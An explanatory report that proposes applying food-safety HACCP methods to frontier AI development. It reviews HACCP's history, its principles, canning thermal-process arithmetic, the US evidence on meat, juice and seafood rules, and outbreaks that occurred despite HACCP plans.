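# Applying Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points (HACCP) to the Development of Frontier AI Models

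## What is HACCP and how does it work in a food plant?

Hazard analysis and critical control points (HACCP, pronounced "hassip") is a method of keeping food safe by controlling how a plant makes it, instead of relying on tests of the finished product. A plant that uses HACCP maps its process, identifies the hazards that could make people ill, finds the steps where it must control them, and sets a measurable limit for each step. Staff monitor whether production stays within the limits, follow written instructions when a batch doesn't, and keep records that an outsider can check. The method originated in the American space programme in the 1960s. US regulators now require it for meat, poultry, seafood and juice, and food companies use it around the world.

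Developers of frontier AI models (general-purpose models at or near the most capable of their time) also make a product in stages and test it before release, so HACCP might also apply to their work. A search in December 2026 found no published HACCP plan for a frontier model, so applying HACCP to one is a proposal, not existing practice. Whether it would work well depends on details missing from a short definition, chiefly what counts as a control and how much a plant must know before it can set a limit.

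### From destroyed batches to controlled processes

Pillsbury, an American food company, joined the space programme as a contractor in 1959 and began making cube-sized foods that would not crumble in zero gravity. The microbiologist Howard Bauman led Pillsbury's work. Paul Lachance of NASA's Manned Spacecraft Center in Houston and scientists at the US Army's laboratories in Natick, Massachusetts, were also involved (Stier and Sperber, 2009, *Happy 50th Birthday to HACCP*). A sick astronaut could endanger a mission, so Lachance set strict limits on microbes in the food. He recalled in an interview, quoted in the trade magazine Food Quality & Safety, that no one in the American food industry had ever faced a demand for zero pathogens.

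At first the team tried to meet the demand by testing. In NASA's *How the Moon Landing Led to Safer Food for Everyone*, Lachance recalls that during the early Gemini flights his team tested finished food thoroughly and destroyed batch after batch because of irregularities. According to Stier and Sperber, manufacturers had to test so much food that little was left to eat.

The trouble is one of arithmetic. Suppose a fraction p of the units in a large batch carries contamination, and a laboratory opens n units at random. Each unit is clean with probability 1 − p, so all n are clean with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of finding at least one bad unit is therefore:

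1 − (1 − p)^n

If one unit in a thousand is bad, a laboratory that tests 60 samples from a batch has about a 6% chance (1 − 0.999^60) of finding a bad one, and otherwise it passes the batch. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 3,000 samples, none of which can be eaten after testing.

| Share of units contaminated | Chance that 60 samples find it | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
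| 1 in 100 | 45% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.6% | 29,956 |

The last column is close to 3/p, so confirming a tenfold lower contamination rate takes ten times as many samples. Sixty clean results rule out, at 95% confidence, only contamination rates above roughly one unit in 20. These figures are optimistic because they hold only if the test never misses contamination and the samples are truly random.

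The solution came from engineering. The Natick laboratories already used failure modes and effects analysis, a procedure for listing the ways a weapon or machine could fail and the consequences of each failure. From 1963, the Apollo Program Office issued reliability guidelines to its contractors that drew partly on this procedure. The guidelines were meant for space hardware, but NASA also considered food mission-critical, so Lachance and Bauman applied them to food. According to NASA, they settled on three principles: identify the points in the process where a hazard could enter, decide how to prevent or control it at each one, and measure those points often. The meticulous records NASA required also became part of the method.

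Accounts of who developed HACCP differ slightly. Bauman (1995) wrote in *The origin and concept of HACCP* that Pillsbury developed the basics with the cooperation of NASA, Natick and a US Air Force space laboratory group. Stier and Sperber trace the idea of a critical control point further back, to munitions makers who needed reliable shells.

Pillsbury presented HACCP at a national conference in 1971, but it drew little enthusiasm. That summer two people died of botulism from canned soup, and the canners' trade association petitioned the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for rules. At the FDA's request, Pillsbury trained the agency's inspectors in September 1972, with 11 days of lectures and discussion and 10 days of evaluating canneries. In 1973 the FDA issued its canned-food regulations, the first regulations based on HACCP. By then Pillsbury had added critical limits and corrective actions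 to the original three principles. Two expert committees, one American and one international, added verification and documentation in 1992, bringing the total to seven.

### Groundwork

The international committee belonged to the Codex Alimentarius Commission, the United Nations' food-standards body. Today's reference text is the 2022 revision of the Commission's *General Principles of Food Hygiene* (1969). Its American counterpart is *HACCP Principles & Application Guidelines* (1997), by the National Advisory Committee on Microbiological Criteria for Foods (NACMCF), which advises the US departments of agriculture and health. The two texts agree on nearly everything, but some of their definitions differ in important ways.

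HACCP builds on prerequisite programmes, which are ordinary good practices such as cleaning, pest control, staff hygiene and training, supplier checks, equipment maintenance and a working recall system. According to Codex Alimentarius, HACCP will not be effective unless these are in place first. Some plants need no critical control points because good hygiene controls every hazard, though they should review that conclusion from time to time. The *Guidebook for Preparation of HACCP Plans*, from the US Department of Agriculture's Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS), similarly allows an American meat plant to judge a hazard not reasonably likely to occur because a prerequisite programme prevents it. That judgement is important because a hazard ruled out at this stage gets no critical limit later.

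Before anyone applies the seven principles, the plant completes five preliminary steps:

1. Assemble a team from several disciplines, such as engineering, production, sanitation and microbiology.
2. Describe the product: ingredients, acidity, processing, packaging, shelf life, storage and distribution.
3. Describe the intended use and the likely users, with attention to vulnerable groups such as hospital patients.
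4. Draw a flow diagram of every step.
5. Confirm the diagram on site.

NACMCF wants the team to include people who work in the operation, because they know its variability and limits. It cautions that a plan written entirely by outsiders may be wrong or incomplete and may lack support in the plant. Besides the main production line, Codex Alimentarius asks for the flow diagram to show every input, including water and packaging, any outsourced process, the places where material goes back for reworking, and the points where waste and by-products leave. Someone who knows the operation then has to compare the diagram with the actual process at all stages and hours of production. Without this check, the team would not find out, for example, that the night shift reworks the previous day's leftovers differently from the day shift.

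### The seven principles

**Hazard analysis** comes first. Codex Alimentarius defines a hazard as any biological, chemical or physical agent in food that could harm health. A *significant* hazard is one that is reasonably likely to occur at an unacceptable level without control, so the business must control it. NACMCF uses "hazard" only for agents reasonably likely to cause illness or injury without control. Under either definition, the team first brainstorms a list of what could enter, grow or survive at each step, then assesses the severity and likelihood of each entry. Entries should be specific enough to identify a cause and therefore a control, such as metal fragments from blades that break during chopping rather than just "metal". The team should also consider known misuse. Codex gives the example of a soup mix that people stir uncooked into a dip.

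Severity can outweigh a low probability. In NACMCF's worked examples, the bacterium *E. coli* O157:H7 is very unlikely to be in raw beef, but it has killed children and elderly people, so the makers of frozen cooked patties must address it. By contrast, the team making boned cooked chicken leaves *Staphylococcus aureus* out of its plan. Workers may well transfer it from their hands, but it makes people ill only after multiplying to about a million per gram, and rapid freezing stops it long before that. Mistakes at this stage are hard to repair, because staff can follow a plan perfectly and still do nothing about a hazard that the team failed to identify.

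**Critical control points** (CCPs) are the steps at which a plant applies a control that is essential to a significant hazard. The 2022 revision of the Codex text offers four questions for finding them, which the team asks at each step where a significant hazard arises:

1. Can prerequisite programmes control the hazard to an acceptable level at this step? If so, the step is not a CCP.
2. Does a specific control for the hazard exist at this step? If not, the step is not a CCP, and the team moves on to later ones.
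3. Will a later step prevent or eliminate the hazard, or reduce it to an acceptable level? If so, that later step should be the CCP.
4. Can this step itself do so? If it can, it is a CCP. If it cannot, the team must modify the step, the process or the product.

If two steps control a hazard only when used together, both are CCPs. The questions are an aid and do not replace expertise, as NACMCF says of its own versions.

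The last branch of question 4 applies when no step offers a control for a significant hazard. Codex Alimentarius then directs the business to change the product or process and repeat the hazard analysis. It does not offer heavier sampling of the finished goods as a substitute. Some tests can still be control points. NACMCF's examples include testing ingredients for chemical residues and testing products for metal. A metal detector on the line can check every package without destroying any.

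**Critical limits** separate acceptable from unacceptable product at a CCP. They have to be observable or measurable, and the plant needs scientific evidence that meeting them controls the hazard. Typical limits cover temperature, time, acidity, moisture and belt speed. Two plants can reach the same safety goal with different limits. In NACMCF's beef patty example, the team wants every patty to get heat equivalent to 155°F (68°C) for 16 seconds. One plant could set limits for oven temperature, humidity, belt speed, and patty thickness and composition, which together guarantee the result. Another could measure the temperature inside the patties as they leave the oven. A plant should not confuse its critical limits with the operating targets it sets for reasons such as taste or throughput.

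**Monitoring** means scheduled measurement against the limit, continuous if possible. The American guidelines from NACMCF advise against using microbiological tests for this, even though the hazard is usually a microbe, for two main reasons. First, the tests take time, and the line keeps running until the result arrives, whereas a thermometer gives its reading at once, so staff can adjust the process before it crosses the limit. Second, the tests have the same sampling problem that the space-food team ran into. Reliably detecting low levels of a pathogen takes so many samples that it is seldom possible, and a plant that takes too few may gain a false sense of security. Dairies therefore check pasteurised milk by the time and temperature of heating, not by testing it for surviving microbes. The committee concedes that some foods and ingredients may have no alternative to microbiological testing,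 and the same limits on sampling apply to them.

A thermometer measures temperature rather than bacteria, so its quick readings are useful for safety only because someone has already established by experiment how many bacteria die at a given temperature in a given time.

**Corrective actions** are the steps a plant decides on and writes down in advance for responding to a deviation. Codex Alimentarius defines a deviation as a failure to meet a critical limit or to follow a good-hygiene procedure; NACMCF uses the word only for critical limits. The plant must bring the step back under control, find the cause, and separate the affected product until a competent person decides what happens to it. The amount of product in doubt depends on how often the plant measures. Continuous monitoring narrows it to whatever was on the line during the lapse, while hourly checks may leave everything since the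 last good reading suspect.

**Validation** means obtaining evidence that a control can control the hazard if staff carry it out properly. **Verification** uses checks beyond routine monitoring, such as calibrating thermometers, reviewing records, auditing, and sampling the product, to confirm that staff are carrying out the control properly and that it works. Microbiological tests are useful here because verification, unlike monitoring, doesn't need immediate results. Under Codex Alimentarius, someone other than the person who monitors and corrects should do the verification. American meat and poultry plants must also reassess their plans at least once a year, and whenever a change of equipment, ingredients or process could affect the hazard analysis.

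The last principle is **documentation**, which covers why the team included or excluded each hazard, what evidence supports each limit, and the daily readings, deviations and repairs. An FDA adviser told NASA that before HACCP, plants did not have to keep safety-related records, and an inspector saw only what was happening on the day of the visit.

### Canned food and botulism

Canned low-acid food (pH above 4.6) is the strongest example of the whole HACCP method. *Clostridium botulinum* is a significant hazard in this food because its spores survive ordinary cooking and can then germinate and grow in the sealed can, producing botulinum toxin, an extremely potent nerve poison.

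For canned beans, applying the four questions to each step shows that the CCP is the retort, the pressure cooker that heats the sealed cans. Washing removes soil and some spores, but neither washing nor filling can reduce the hazard to an acceptable level, and a later step can. At the retort, a specific control exists, the heat can destroy the spores, and no later step will. The retort is also an eliminating step, meaning one that reliably destroys the hazard (the industry calls it a kill step). Not every food has such a step.

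How much heat is enough? At a constant temperature, bacterial spores die by a constant proportion in each unit of time. Food scientists call the time needed to kill 90% of them the D-value. If N₀ spores are present at the start, the number left after t minutes is:

N = N₀ × 10^(−t/D)

*100 years of thermal processing research* (Tucker, 2023) gives the widely accepted D-value for *C. botulinum* as 0.21 minutes at 121.1°C (250°F). The industry standard is twelve tenfold reductions, which take 12 × 0.21 = 2.52 minutes. FSIS's *Principles of Thermal Processing* (2005) uses a D-value of 0.2 minutes, which gives 2.4 minutes, while FSIS's *Principles of Thermal Processing* (2022) uses 0.23, which gives 2.76, and rounds up to 3. Canners know three minutes as the minimum "botulinum cook". The experimental basis for this minimum dates to 1922, when J. R. Esty and K. F. Meyer heated spores of 109 strains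 in sealed glass tubes and found that the toughest needed 2.82 minutes at this temperature.

Twelve tenfold reductions protect consumers mainly because food starts with few spores. The 2005 FSIS text puts natural contamination of meat at between 0.1 and 7 spores per kilogram, and a can that starts with one spore has a one-in-a-trillion chance of still containing it after twelve reductions. The same text gives the usual explanation for the number twelve, which is that a heavy load would be 10^12 spores in a can and twelve reductions would leave a one-in-a-billion chance of a survivor. Those figures are inconsistent, because cutting 10^12 spores by a factor of 10^12 leaves one spore on average. Tucker instead bases the safety argument on the most spores that could physically fit into a millilitre, calculated at about 2.9 × 10^12. Three minutes of heating achieves slightly more than fourteen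 reductions, which would probably kill even that many.

No sampling scheme could confirm a failure rate of one in a trillion, because by the 3/p rule it would take three trillion cans. Confidence in that rate comes from measuring how fast spores die when there are billions to count, and then extrapolating.

Most cans get more heat than is needed to prevent botulism because canners also want to kill *Clostridium sporogenes*, a harmless relative that spoils food and resists heat about five times as well. Five tenfold reductions of that organism take about 6 minutes, which FSIS calculates is enough for 26 tenfold reductions of *C. botulinum*. Canners therefore have a commercial reason to set a stricter limit than public health requires. A badly underheated batch is also likely to spoil from harmless organisms, which gives the canner a warning.

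These times apply to the coldest part of the food, which heat takes time to reach. Engineers place a temperature sensor at the slowest-heating point of a test can, which is the centre for a dense product such as corned beef hash and lower down for beans in brine, where the liquid circulates. They then measure how that point warms up under the worst conditions likely in production. In one example in the 2022 FSIS training material, raising the fill of a can of beans in brine from 7.8 to 9.2 ounces lengthens the required process from 41 to 66 minutes. In the United States, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Establishing scheduled processes* (2024) requires people with expert knowledge of heat processing, known in the trade as processing authorities, to set the schedule for low-acid canned food. They must allow for seasonal changes, crop varieties and other variation. The schedule applies to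 one product in one container on one system, and the plant may not change it without consulting the expert. This work is an example of validation, and the experts can confirm the calculated schedule by putting spores into test cans and processing them.

Suppose the schedule requires 50 minutes at 250°F, with a maximum fill weight and a minimum starting temperature. These are the critical limits. The plant might run its retort at 252°F for 52 minutes so that small fluctuations don't breach them, which FSIS's *Process Deviations* (2021) expressly permits. The plant monitors the process rather than opening cans to look for spores. The federal rules in the eCFR require a device that permanently records the retort's temperature. If the device uses a paper chart, the markings near the process temperature can be no more than 2°F apart.

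Now suppose the chart shows that the steam pressure dropped and the food reached only 240°F. The D-value of *C. botulinum* rises tenfold for every 18°F (10°C) drop in temperature, so a drop of 10°F multiplies it by 10^(10/18), or about 3.6. Three minutes at the cold spot now achieve about four tenfold reductions instead of the intended fourteen, but the cans look the same as properly processed ones.

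The plant has to hold the affected cans. Under FDA's *Guide to Inspections of Low Acid Canned Food 13*, it must either fully reprocess the whole lot or set it aside for a processing authority to evaluate. Unless the evaluation shows that the heat was sufficient, the plant must reprocess the cans or destroy them. For canned meat and poultry, FSIS's *Processing Deviations* (2022) also requires the plant to give the inspector a full description of the deviation, the expert's written report and the proposed fate of the product. The plant can't ship any of it until the agency approves. Canners under the FDA must also notify that agency of process deviations, according to FDA's *Guide to Inspections of Low Acid Canned Food 12*.

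Records alone can also reveal an underheated batch after cooking. Under FDA's *Guide to Inspections of Low Acid Canned Food 42*, a qualified manager must review them within one working day of the process and before the cans leave the plant. A missing entry is itself a problem, because without repeated readings nobody can be sure that the temperature stayed above the minimum. Experts sometimes disregard such gaps. FDA's *Guide to Inspections of Low Acid Canned Food 15* describes evaluations in which the processing authority ignored missing temperatures from the venting stage, when steam drives the air out of the retort, because it assumed that probably nothing had gone wrong.

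## Has HACCP made food safer?

Canned food is an easy case for HACCP because heating the cans in a retort destroys the hazard, and engineers know by how much. Raw meat is harder because no step eliminates the hazard before the customer cooks it. The United States provided this harder test, and the most data, when it made HACCP compulsory in meat and poultry plants. Contamination fell afterwards, but it is much less clear how much of the fall was due to HACCP or whether fewer people became ill.

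### The 1996 meat and poultry rule

In 1993, undercooked hamburgers carrying *E. coli* O157:H7 killed four children, leading to congressional inquiries and a series of reforms, according to the Consumer Federation of America's *The Promise and Problems of HACCP* (2015). FSIS issued its HACCP rule three years later. According to FSIS's *HACCP Implementation*, the rule required every plant to have a HACCP plan and written sanitation procedures. It also required slaughter plants to test for ordinary *E. coli*, a sign of faecal contamination, and required both slaughter plants and makers of raw ground products to meet *Salmonella* performance standards, which cap the share of samples that may test positive.

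The standards were lenient. FSIS set each one at the national contamination rate before the rule, which was 20% for broilers (young chickens). Inspectors took 51 samples from a plant and allowed up to 12 positives, so a plant with a contamination rate of exactly 20% had an 80% chance of passing.

The standards applied to large plants from January 1998, small plants from January 1999 and very small plants from January 2000. The table shows the percentage of samples that tested positive for *Salmonella*. The figures come from FSIS's *Progress Report on Salmonella Testing of Raw Meat and Poultry Products, 1998-2003* and its *Progress Report on Salmonella and Campylobacter Testing of Raw Meat and Poultry* (2021).

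| Product | Before the rule | 2000 | 2005 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broilers | 20.0 | 9.1 | 16.3 | 6.5 |
| Market hogs | 8.7 | 6.2 | 3.7 | 3.3 |
| Cows and bulls | 2.7 | 2.2 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| Steers and heifers | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Ground beef | 7.5 | 3.3 | 1.1 | 2.4 |
| Ground chicken | 44.6 | 13.8 | 32.4 | 30.9 |
| Ground turkey | 49.9 | 25.7 | 23.2 | 12.3 |

All seven products were below their starting level in each of these years, and by 2014 the broiler figure had fallen to 3.8%. The comparison with the starting levels has weaknesses, most of which FSIS acknowledges. The surveys before the rule weighted each plant by its output, while the later figures pool whatever samples inspectors took from a changing set of plants.

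This bias matters a good deal for ground beef. Between 1998 and 2003 the pooled rate was 2.8%, but large plants, which supplied only 4% of the samples, had a rate of 4.4%. If large plants grind most of the country's beef, the real fall from 7.5% was smaller than the drop to 2.8%. For chicken the bias probably runs the other way, since large plants had lower rates than small ones. A Department of Agriculture review panel also pointed to major differences between the old and new methods of sampling carcasses, according to the poultry trade outlet WATTAgNet.

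There was no control group either, because the rule covered every federally inspected plant. *Testing for Salmonella in raw meat and poultry products* (Rose, Hill and colleagues, 2002) analysed 98,204 samples from the first three years and suggested that antimicrobial treatments and other industry improvements made at the same time may explain part of the decrease. FSIS itself thought HACCP alone was unlikely to account for the first year's results.

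The broiler figures from 2000 to 2005 are the hardest to reconcile with the claim that HACCP made food safer. The *Salmonella* contamination rate rose from 9.1% to 16.3%, even though every plant had a HACCP plan throughout. The rate fell after 2006, when FSIS began sorting plants into three categories by their test results, testing the worse ones more often and publishing the names of poor performers. In 2011 the agency also tightened the broiler standard from 20% to 7.5%.

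FSIS warns against comparing figures from before and after 2006, because it changed how it chose plants to test. But the new scheme concentrated on plants with more positives, which should have raised the measured rate. *Food safety, reputation, and regulation* (Bovay, 2022) reviews evidence that public disclosure improved chicken plants' test results. So pressure over test results probably explains a good part of the later fall in the rate, which HACCP plans alone had not produced.

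In the longest evaluation, *Changes in Salmonella Contamination in Meat and Poultry*, Williams, Ebel and colleagues (2020) compared over 650,000 samples that FSIS took in plants between 2000 and 2018 with about 100,000 retail samples. They found that contamination fell overall, but that the size and even the direction of the change varied between products and periods. They too were unable to identify the causes from the data. Contamination of chicken parts fell by 75%, far more than FSIS had predicted from its new standard for them. According to Food Safety Magazine, the agency's possible explanations included stricter demands from retailers and better animal husbandry.

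The evidence from Swedish animal feed has a similar problem. *The Importance of Hazard Analysis by Critical Control Point* follows infections in broiler flocks after feed makers introduced HACCP-based monitoring for *Salmonella*, voluntarily in 1984 and by law from 1991. But in 1984 Sweden also made testing of flocks before slaughter mandatory and stopped compensating farmers for destroying infected birds. Infections changed little for four years and then fell considerably, and any of the three changes could have contributed.

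### Did fewer people fall ill?

The most favourable estimate comes from Michael Williams and Eric Ebel, who work for FSIS, the agency that wrote the rule. Their 2012 study estimated that broiler contamination fell by 56% between 1995 and 2000, and that chicken caused 190,000 fewer *Salmonella* illnesses in 2000 than in 1995, according to Food Safety News' *25 years later FSIS final rule on pathogen reduction*. The illness figure comes from a model that combines disease surveillance with surveys of slaughter plants, so it is subject to the same uncertainty about what caused the fall in contamination. Most of the benefit came by 2000. The model showed only a further 13% fall in contamination from 2000 to 2007, according to the NCC Washington Report (2012), the chicken industry's newsletter.

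National figures for human illness show no comparable improvement. *Effect of Diagnostic Test Type on Detection of Salmonella Infections* (Tierney, Louis and colleagues) uses data from FoodNet, a surveillance network that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) runs with ten states. It estimates that there were 13.3 Salmonella infections per 100,000 people in 2004, 14.6 in 2014 and 15.6 in 2024. The uncertainty ranges overlap, and the paper describes the trend as stable. The government's target for 2010 was 6.8 cases per 100,000. The target for 2030 is 11.5, which counts only infections acquired in the United States and excludes typhoid and paratyphoid. The 2024 figure on that measure was 15.2.

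Changes in diagnosis may partly explain why illness stayed level while contamination halved. Since 2013 doctors have increasingly used rapid tests that detect a pathogen's genetic material or proteins without growing it in a laboratory. These tests pick up milder infections that used to go unrecorded, which could hide a real decline. Tierney and colleagues compared 2006–2014 with 2015–2023 and found that infections confirmed by laboratory culture fell 9%, from 15.7 to 14.3 per 100,000. This suggests that better diagnosis can hide some progress, but probably not a halving.

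In 2011 FSIS argued that a rise in illness from one food could mask a fall in illness from another, according to WATTAgNet's *Will tougher Salmonella standards for poultry reduce human illness*. This is partly plausible, because if poultry causes about a fifth of cases, halving the illness from poultry cuts the total by only a tenth, which is easy to miss. But FSIS's *Exploratory Salmonella Sampling Report* (2024) says that even the illness attributed to poultry has remained steady, despite a 50% decrease in the share of poultry carrying *Salmonella*.

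More troubling, the standards may measure the wrong thing. A sample counts as positive regardless of how many bacteria it holds or how often the strain makes people ill. Plants could therefore clean up lightly contaminated birds and leave most of the danger in place.

Critics go further and say that contamination and illness are unrelated. One, writing in WATTAgNet, found no significant correlation between yearly *Salmonella* rates on chicken and human cases. But he also found none between two official measures of human cases, which should rise and fall together. Data that noisy could easily fail to show a real effect.

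### Juice and seafood

The juice rule offers a cleaner test. It took effect between 2002 and 2004, depending on the size of the business, and requires a validated treatment that reduces the most important pathogen 100,000-fold. Businesses that make juice and sell it only directly to consumers are exempt.

*The economic impact of the Food and Drug Administration's Final Juice HACCP* (Minor and Parrett, 2017) estimated from CDC data for 1998 to 2008 that the FDA's juice HACCP rule prevented between 462 and 508 illnesses a year, and that its benefits compared favourably with its cost. The paper used difference-in-differences, which takes the change in a group that a policy affects and subtracts the change over the same period in a group that it doesn't. This removes trends common to both groups, such as better reporting of outbreaks.

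That estimate is surprisingly large. *Juice-Associated Outbreaks of Human Illness in the United States, 1995 through 2005* (Vojdani, Beuchat and Tauxe, 2008) lists only 1,366 reported illnesses in eleven years. Its figures average about 210 a year in the three years before the rule and 136 a year in the four years from 2002. Minor and Parrett studied "juice-bearing products", which may be a wider category, and their method can give a number larger than the raw fall if illness rose in the comparison group. Still, the direction of the effect is more certain than its size. One outbreak in 1999 accounts for nearly two-thirds of the illnesses in the three years before the rule.

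The details of the later outbreaks are more persuasive, because juice treated as the rule requires caused very little known illness. Of the 543 people who fell ill between 2002 and 2005, 512 had drunk juice that was not covered by the rule or came from a producer that did not meet its requirements.

Some of the improvement came from the compulsory treatment rather than the planning around it. A food processors' association quoted by Just Food said that the 100,000-fold reduction would clearly require pasteurisation or an equivalent. It had asked the FDA to require such treatment directly for all juice, believing this would work better than HACCP alone.

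Seafood came under a HACCP rule in 1997, but many firms didn't follow it. *Food Safety* (2001), an audit by Congress's General Accounting Office (GAO), found some progress but important weaknesses. Only 44% of firms had a complete working plan in 1999, up from 31% a year earlier, according to Supermarket News. *GAO gives failing grade to FDA seafood HACCP program*, a summary of the audit by the campaign group CSPI, reports that the FDA inspected processors once every year or two, took months to tell them about violations, and didn't use microbial testing to check whether the programme worked. A 2004 GAO follow-up found some improvement in the oversight of imports, which make up more than 80% of the seafood Americans eat. These findings are weak evidence of whether HACCP works for seafood, because many firms hadn't fully adopted it.

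*Federal Regulation of Food Safety*, from the Mercatus Center, a think tank that favours free markets, argues that raw oysters have no control point at which contamination can be reduced, and that illnesses from them had almost doubled by 2011 despite the rule. It concludes that making the whole industry use HACCP was mostly a waste. That doesn't follow for fish that a plant cooks or cans. The objection is fair for oysters, and the Codex remedy would be to change the product or the process.

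### Ground beef and ready-to-eat meat

People often credit HACCP with reducing two other hazards, but in both cases regulators changed several things at once. For *E. coli* O157:H7, FSIS declared in 1994 that it was illegal to sell raw ground beef containing the bacterium, and began testing for it. Restaurants revised their cooking temperatures and local authorities upgraded their health codes. All this began before any large meat plant had to have a HACCP plan. The ban gave companies a strong reason to find and remove the bacterium, and they could use HACCP to organise that work. Before-and-after figures can't separate the effects of the two.

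*Listeria monocytogenes* is now rare in ready-to-eat meat, such as sliced ham. FSIS's *Sampling Project Results Data* (2021) records 17 positives among 7,509 samples in one testing programme, or 0.07% after weighting by production. This figure doesn't measure change over time, so it can't show what made contamination rare. Cooking kills *Listeria*, but slicers and other surfaces can recontaminate the meat. Control after cooking therefore depends heavily on sanitation, which is usually a prerequisite programme. FSIS also tested for *Listeria*, treated any positive product as illegal to sell, and in 2003 added a rule on contamination after cooking.

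Future evaluations will have less data. *CDC Scales Back Foodborne Illness Tracking* (Edwards, 2025) reports that since July 2025 the CDC has required FoodNet's states to track only *Salmonella* and Shiga toxin-producing *E. coli* (the group that includes O157:H7). The states no longer have to track *Listeria*.

### What it cost, and who closed

FSIS predicted in 1996 that the meat and poultry rule would cost 0.12 cents per pound. Economists' later estimates varied widely, and two were around one cent per pound.

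Small plants bore more of the burden. *The Impact of HACCP on Costs and Product Exit* (Hooker, Nayga and Siebert, 2002) surveyed small and very small meat processors and found that the very small ones had higher compliance costs, even after allowing for scale. This makes sense, since a hazard analysis takes much the same work however much a plant produces. Some plants also dropped products because of the rule.

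Some plants may have closed because of the rule. Muth, Wohlgenant and Karns (2007), in *Did the Pathogen Reduction ... Regulation Cause Slaughter Plants to Exit?*, compared closures before, during and after its introduction. Small and very small meat slaughter plants were more likely to close during the introduction than before it, but less likely afterwards, which suggests that the rule hastened the closure of plants that were already struggling. The rule had little effect on small poultry plants at first and may have had some later.

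### Supreme Beef and the *Salmonella* standards

The performance standards were the part of the 1996 rule that measured results, and a court soon weakened them. Under the rule, a plant that failed three consecutive sets of *Salmonella* tests had by definition failed to maintain an adequate HACCP plan. FSIS would then suspend inspection, shutting the plant down because it can't legally sell uninspected meat.

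Supreme Beef Processors, a Texas beef grinder, adopted a HACCP plan in June 1998, and FSIS began testing its product that November. After the plant failed the tests, the company promised to meet the 7.5% standard within 180 days but did not explain how, according to the Animal Legal & Historical Center's *Supreme Beef Processors, Inc. v. U.S. Dept. of Agriculture*. Supreme Beef sued on the day FSIS planned to withdraw its inspectors.

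The company argued that the *Salmonella* was already in the meat it bought, and in December 2001 a federal appeals court agreed. The court held that the meat inspection law does not let the department regulate characteristics that raw materials had before they reached the plant (CIDRAP, *Appeals court invalidates USDA's Salmonella standard for meat*, 2001). FSIS could still act against a plant for poor sanitation or for breaching the HACCP requirements, but not solely for failing the *Salmonella* standard. A bill in Congress to restore that power did not become law.

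FSIS then relied on publicity and extra testing until August 2024, when it proposed a legally enforceable standard. The standard would have banned the sale of raw chicken carcasses, chicken parts, and ground chicken and turkey that contained both at least 10 *Salmonella* bacteria per gram and any detectable amount of a strain of particular concern. The National Chicken Council's *Salmonella Framework for Raw Poultry Products Critical Review* (2025) quotes the wording. The proposal addressed the main flaw in the old standards by counting bacteria and distinguishing strains. FSIS withdrew it in April 2025 (FSIS, 2025).

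### Why the 2011 law went beyond HACCP

Until 2011, American law required HACCP only for particular foods. That year, the FDA Food Safety Modernization Act required most other food manufacturers to analyse their hazards and adopt "preventive controls", a broader category than critical control points. A preventive control can be a heating step with a critical limit, but it can also be a cleaning routine, a check on suppliers, or a procedure that keeps peanuts out of a product whose label doesn't mention them.

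The change dealt with a gap in HACCP. A factory cannot measure and stop allergens, or bacteria living in its drains, at any single step, so a plan built around critical control points can leave them to prerequisite programmes, which get less scrutiny. The law made these prerequisite measures part of the safety plan wherever controlling a hazard depends on them.

Evidence that the law has worked is thin. The FDA predicted that it would prevent nearly a million illnesses a year, at an annual cost of about $648 million, according to the University of Florida's agricultural institute (UF/IFAS). Bovay looked at actual outcomes for fresh produce and found no improvement after the law's produce rule took effect, but that rule governs farms, so the result is weak evidence about factories.

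### Where the evidence is strong

The case for HACCP is strongest where a plant can destroy a hazard with a treatment it can measure. The evidence comes from laboratory studies of the treatment itself for canning, and from outbreaks for juice. Even in these cases, most of the safety benefit comes from the treatment. HACCP makes sure that the plant applies it to every batch and can prove that it did.

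For raw meat and poultry, the 1996 package of HACCP plans, sanitation, testing and standards very probably reduced contamination, at least at first. Nobody has separated the effect of the plans from that of the other measures, and the rise in broiler contamination after 2000 suggests that contamination can increase again despite the plans when plants aren't under pressure over results. Human salmonellosis shows little sign of a lasting fall. For seafood and ready-to-eat meat, the studies don't show an effect of HACCP either way.

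The most important question in applying HACCP to frontier models is therefore whether training has anything like a step that eliminates a hazard. If it doesn't, the closer precedent is raw chicken, which is processed without such a step.

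## Why have food plants with HACCP plans still caused outbreaks?

Raw chicken reaches the shops with bacteria on it because no step in the plant destroys them. But outbreaks have also come from factories that cooked, roasted or pasteurised their food, and official investigations have traced these to failures in different parts of HACCP. A team can leave a hazard out of its analysis, or food can pick up bacteria after the critical control point. A manager can falsify records, and an auditor can give an unsafe plant a good score. The table lists one case of each.

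| Outbreak | Food | People ill | Deaths | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByHeart, United States, 2025 | Powdered infant formula | 48 | 0 | Industry guidance did not treat the bacterium as a hazard in formula |
| Maple Leaf Foods, Canada, 2008 | Sliced cooked meat | 57 | 22 | Contamination after cooking |
| John Tudor & Son, Wales, 2005 | Cooked meat for schools | 157 | 1 | False records that inspectors accepted |
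| Peanut Corporation of America, 2008–09 | Peanut butter and paste | 714 | Up to 9 | Favourable audits of an unsafe plant |

### A hazard missing from the analysis

On 7 November 2025 the CDC told the FDA about 13 babies with botulism who had drunk ByHeart powdered formula, according to FDA's *Clostridium botulinum/Infant Formula/Nov 2025*. ByHeart, which had about 1% of the American market, recalled two lots on 8 November and all its formula on 11 November. FDA's *Outbreak Investigation of Infant Botulism* (2025) gives a final count of 28 confirmed and 20 probable cases in 17 states. All 48 babies went to hospital. This was the first documented outbreak of botulism from infant formula in the United States.

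Adults can usually swallow *C. botulinum* spores without harm. A baby's gut lacks the mature bacteria that would suppress the spores, so they can grow and produce toxin. Pasteurisation kills *Salmonella* and *Cronobacter*, the two bacteria that federal rules require formula makers to test for, but it doesn't kill the spores.

The spores probably came in with an ingredient. Genetic sequencing matched bacteria from one lot of organic whole milk powder to bacteria from a sick baby and from finished formula. FDA inspectors wrote that raw materials were a more likely source than the plant's equipment or storage (Marler, 2026, *FDA's ByHeart inspection report is finally public*). The FDA traced five lots of formula back to eight lots of milk powder and then to 33 lots of fluid milk, but its *Post-Outbreak Response Activities* says the agency has not identified a root cause of the contamination.

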